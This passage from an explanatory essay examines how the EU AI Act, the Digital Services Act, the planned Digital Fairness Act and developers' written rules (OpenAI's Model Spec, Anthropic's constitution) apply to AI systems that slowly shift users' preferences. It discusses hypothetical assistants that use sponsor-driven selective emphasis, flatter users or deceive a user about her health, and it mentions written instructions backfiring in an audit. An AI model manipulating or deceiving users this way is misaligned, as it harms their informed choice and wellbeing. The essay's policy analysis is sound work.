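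The limit on influence treats a small shift in Joan's preference towards glass the same whether it came from a sponsor's slanted descriptions or from seeing a friend's kitchen. Under the process test, the slanted descriptions would make the assistant fail unless a label helped Joan recognise what was happening, which the labels in the book experiment mostly failed to do.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

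None of the five tests requires proof that anyone intended to change people. Intention matters more in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative systems. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that several conditions must all hold for the ban to apply. The list below combines its explanation with the legal text in INNOQ's *Article 5 — Prohibited AI Practices*.

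1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The system does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

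According to the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which reproduces part of the act's preamble, significant harm includes sufficiently serious effects on physical health, psychological health or finances.

The ban covers some unintended influence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers changed the original proposal so that distorted behaviour could count even if it was an unintended effect of the system. But the second condition still includes the word "purposefully", and it is hard to say what purpose a chatbot has if users' thumbs-up ratings trained it to flatter them.

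The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, suggest that a provider isn't excused just because it meant no harm. In their example, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques should build in proportionate safeguards before releasing it and prevent harmful behaviour that the provider can reasonably foresee.

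The ban is harder to apply to gradual change. Someone would have to identify a decision that the person would not otherwise have made and connect it to significant harm. If an assistant moves someone's tastes by 0.01 points a day, there may be no such decision. The Commission also says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

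Joan's assistant probably falls outside the ban, since owning too much glass isn't a significant harm. An assistant that used deceptive techniques to sell payday loans could fall within it. An assistant that openly refuses Alice's order uses no manipulative technique. The ban might apply to the assistant that soothed her if it deceived her about her health and she became ill. The neighbours' mediator would normally fall outside the ban, because agreeing to close a street does the neighbours no significant harm.

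The Commission points out that a practice the ban doesn't cover may still be illegal under consumer or data protection law. The ban took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under it.

### Rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with recommender systems. Online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling the user.

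That option protects people less if the recommender has already changed what they want or, as in the experiment on X, which accounts they follow.

Another part of the act comes closer to covering slow, unintended change. Every year, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include harm to public debate and to people's mental well-being, and nobody has to prove that the company intended them. But the act covers a shift in what people want only if it contributes to one of the listed harms.

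The act also forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, except where EU consumer law already covers the practice. Joan's assistant might count as a recommender if an online marketplace runs it. The act usually wouldn't cover Alice's private assistant or the neighbours' mediator, because they don't distribute content to the public.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The European Commission held a public consultation on it in 2025 that covered manipulative design, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last three months of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act doesn't yet protect anyone. Rules on addictive design might help with a feed that slowly makes people want to keep scrolling, and rules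 on unfair personalisation might help Joan, but neither seems aimed at mediators.

### Developers' written rules

AI companies also write rules for their own models. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has since revised, tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It lists psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways an assistant might do so.

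Joan's assistant uses selective emphasis with steel kettles, but the agenda is the sponsor's, so that sentence alone may not settle her case. The sentence would apply more clearly to a mediator that favoured its own opinion about the street. In Alice's case, the only agenda is her own, and the conflict is between two of her instructions.

The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's ability to reason. It also bars businesses that use Claude from having it manipulate users against their interests. These rules would cover Joan's assistant if making steel sound dull counts as manipulation, which depends on which of the disputed definitions is used. They would stop the mediator from using manipulative wording but would allow an accurate argument to change Nadia's mind.

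The constitution comes close to the endorsement test when it treats people's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. This is relevant to Alice, but the constitution doesn't specify whether her morning or evening reflection should count.

Both documents mainly guide what a model does in conversation, and written instructions can fail or even backfire, as they did with GPT-5.1 in the flight audit. Slow change is even harder to prevent, because a model that handles one conversation at a time can follow all its rules and still contribute to a drift of 0.01 points a day. The company would have to compare groups of users over months to detect that drift, and neither document's rule against manipulation specifies how much drift is too much.
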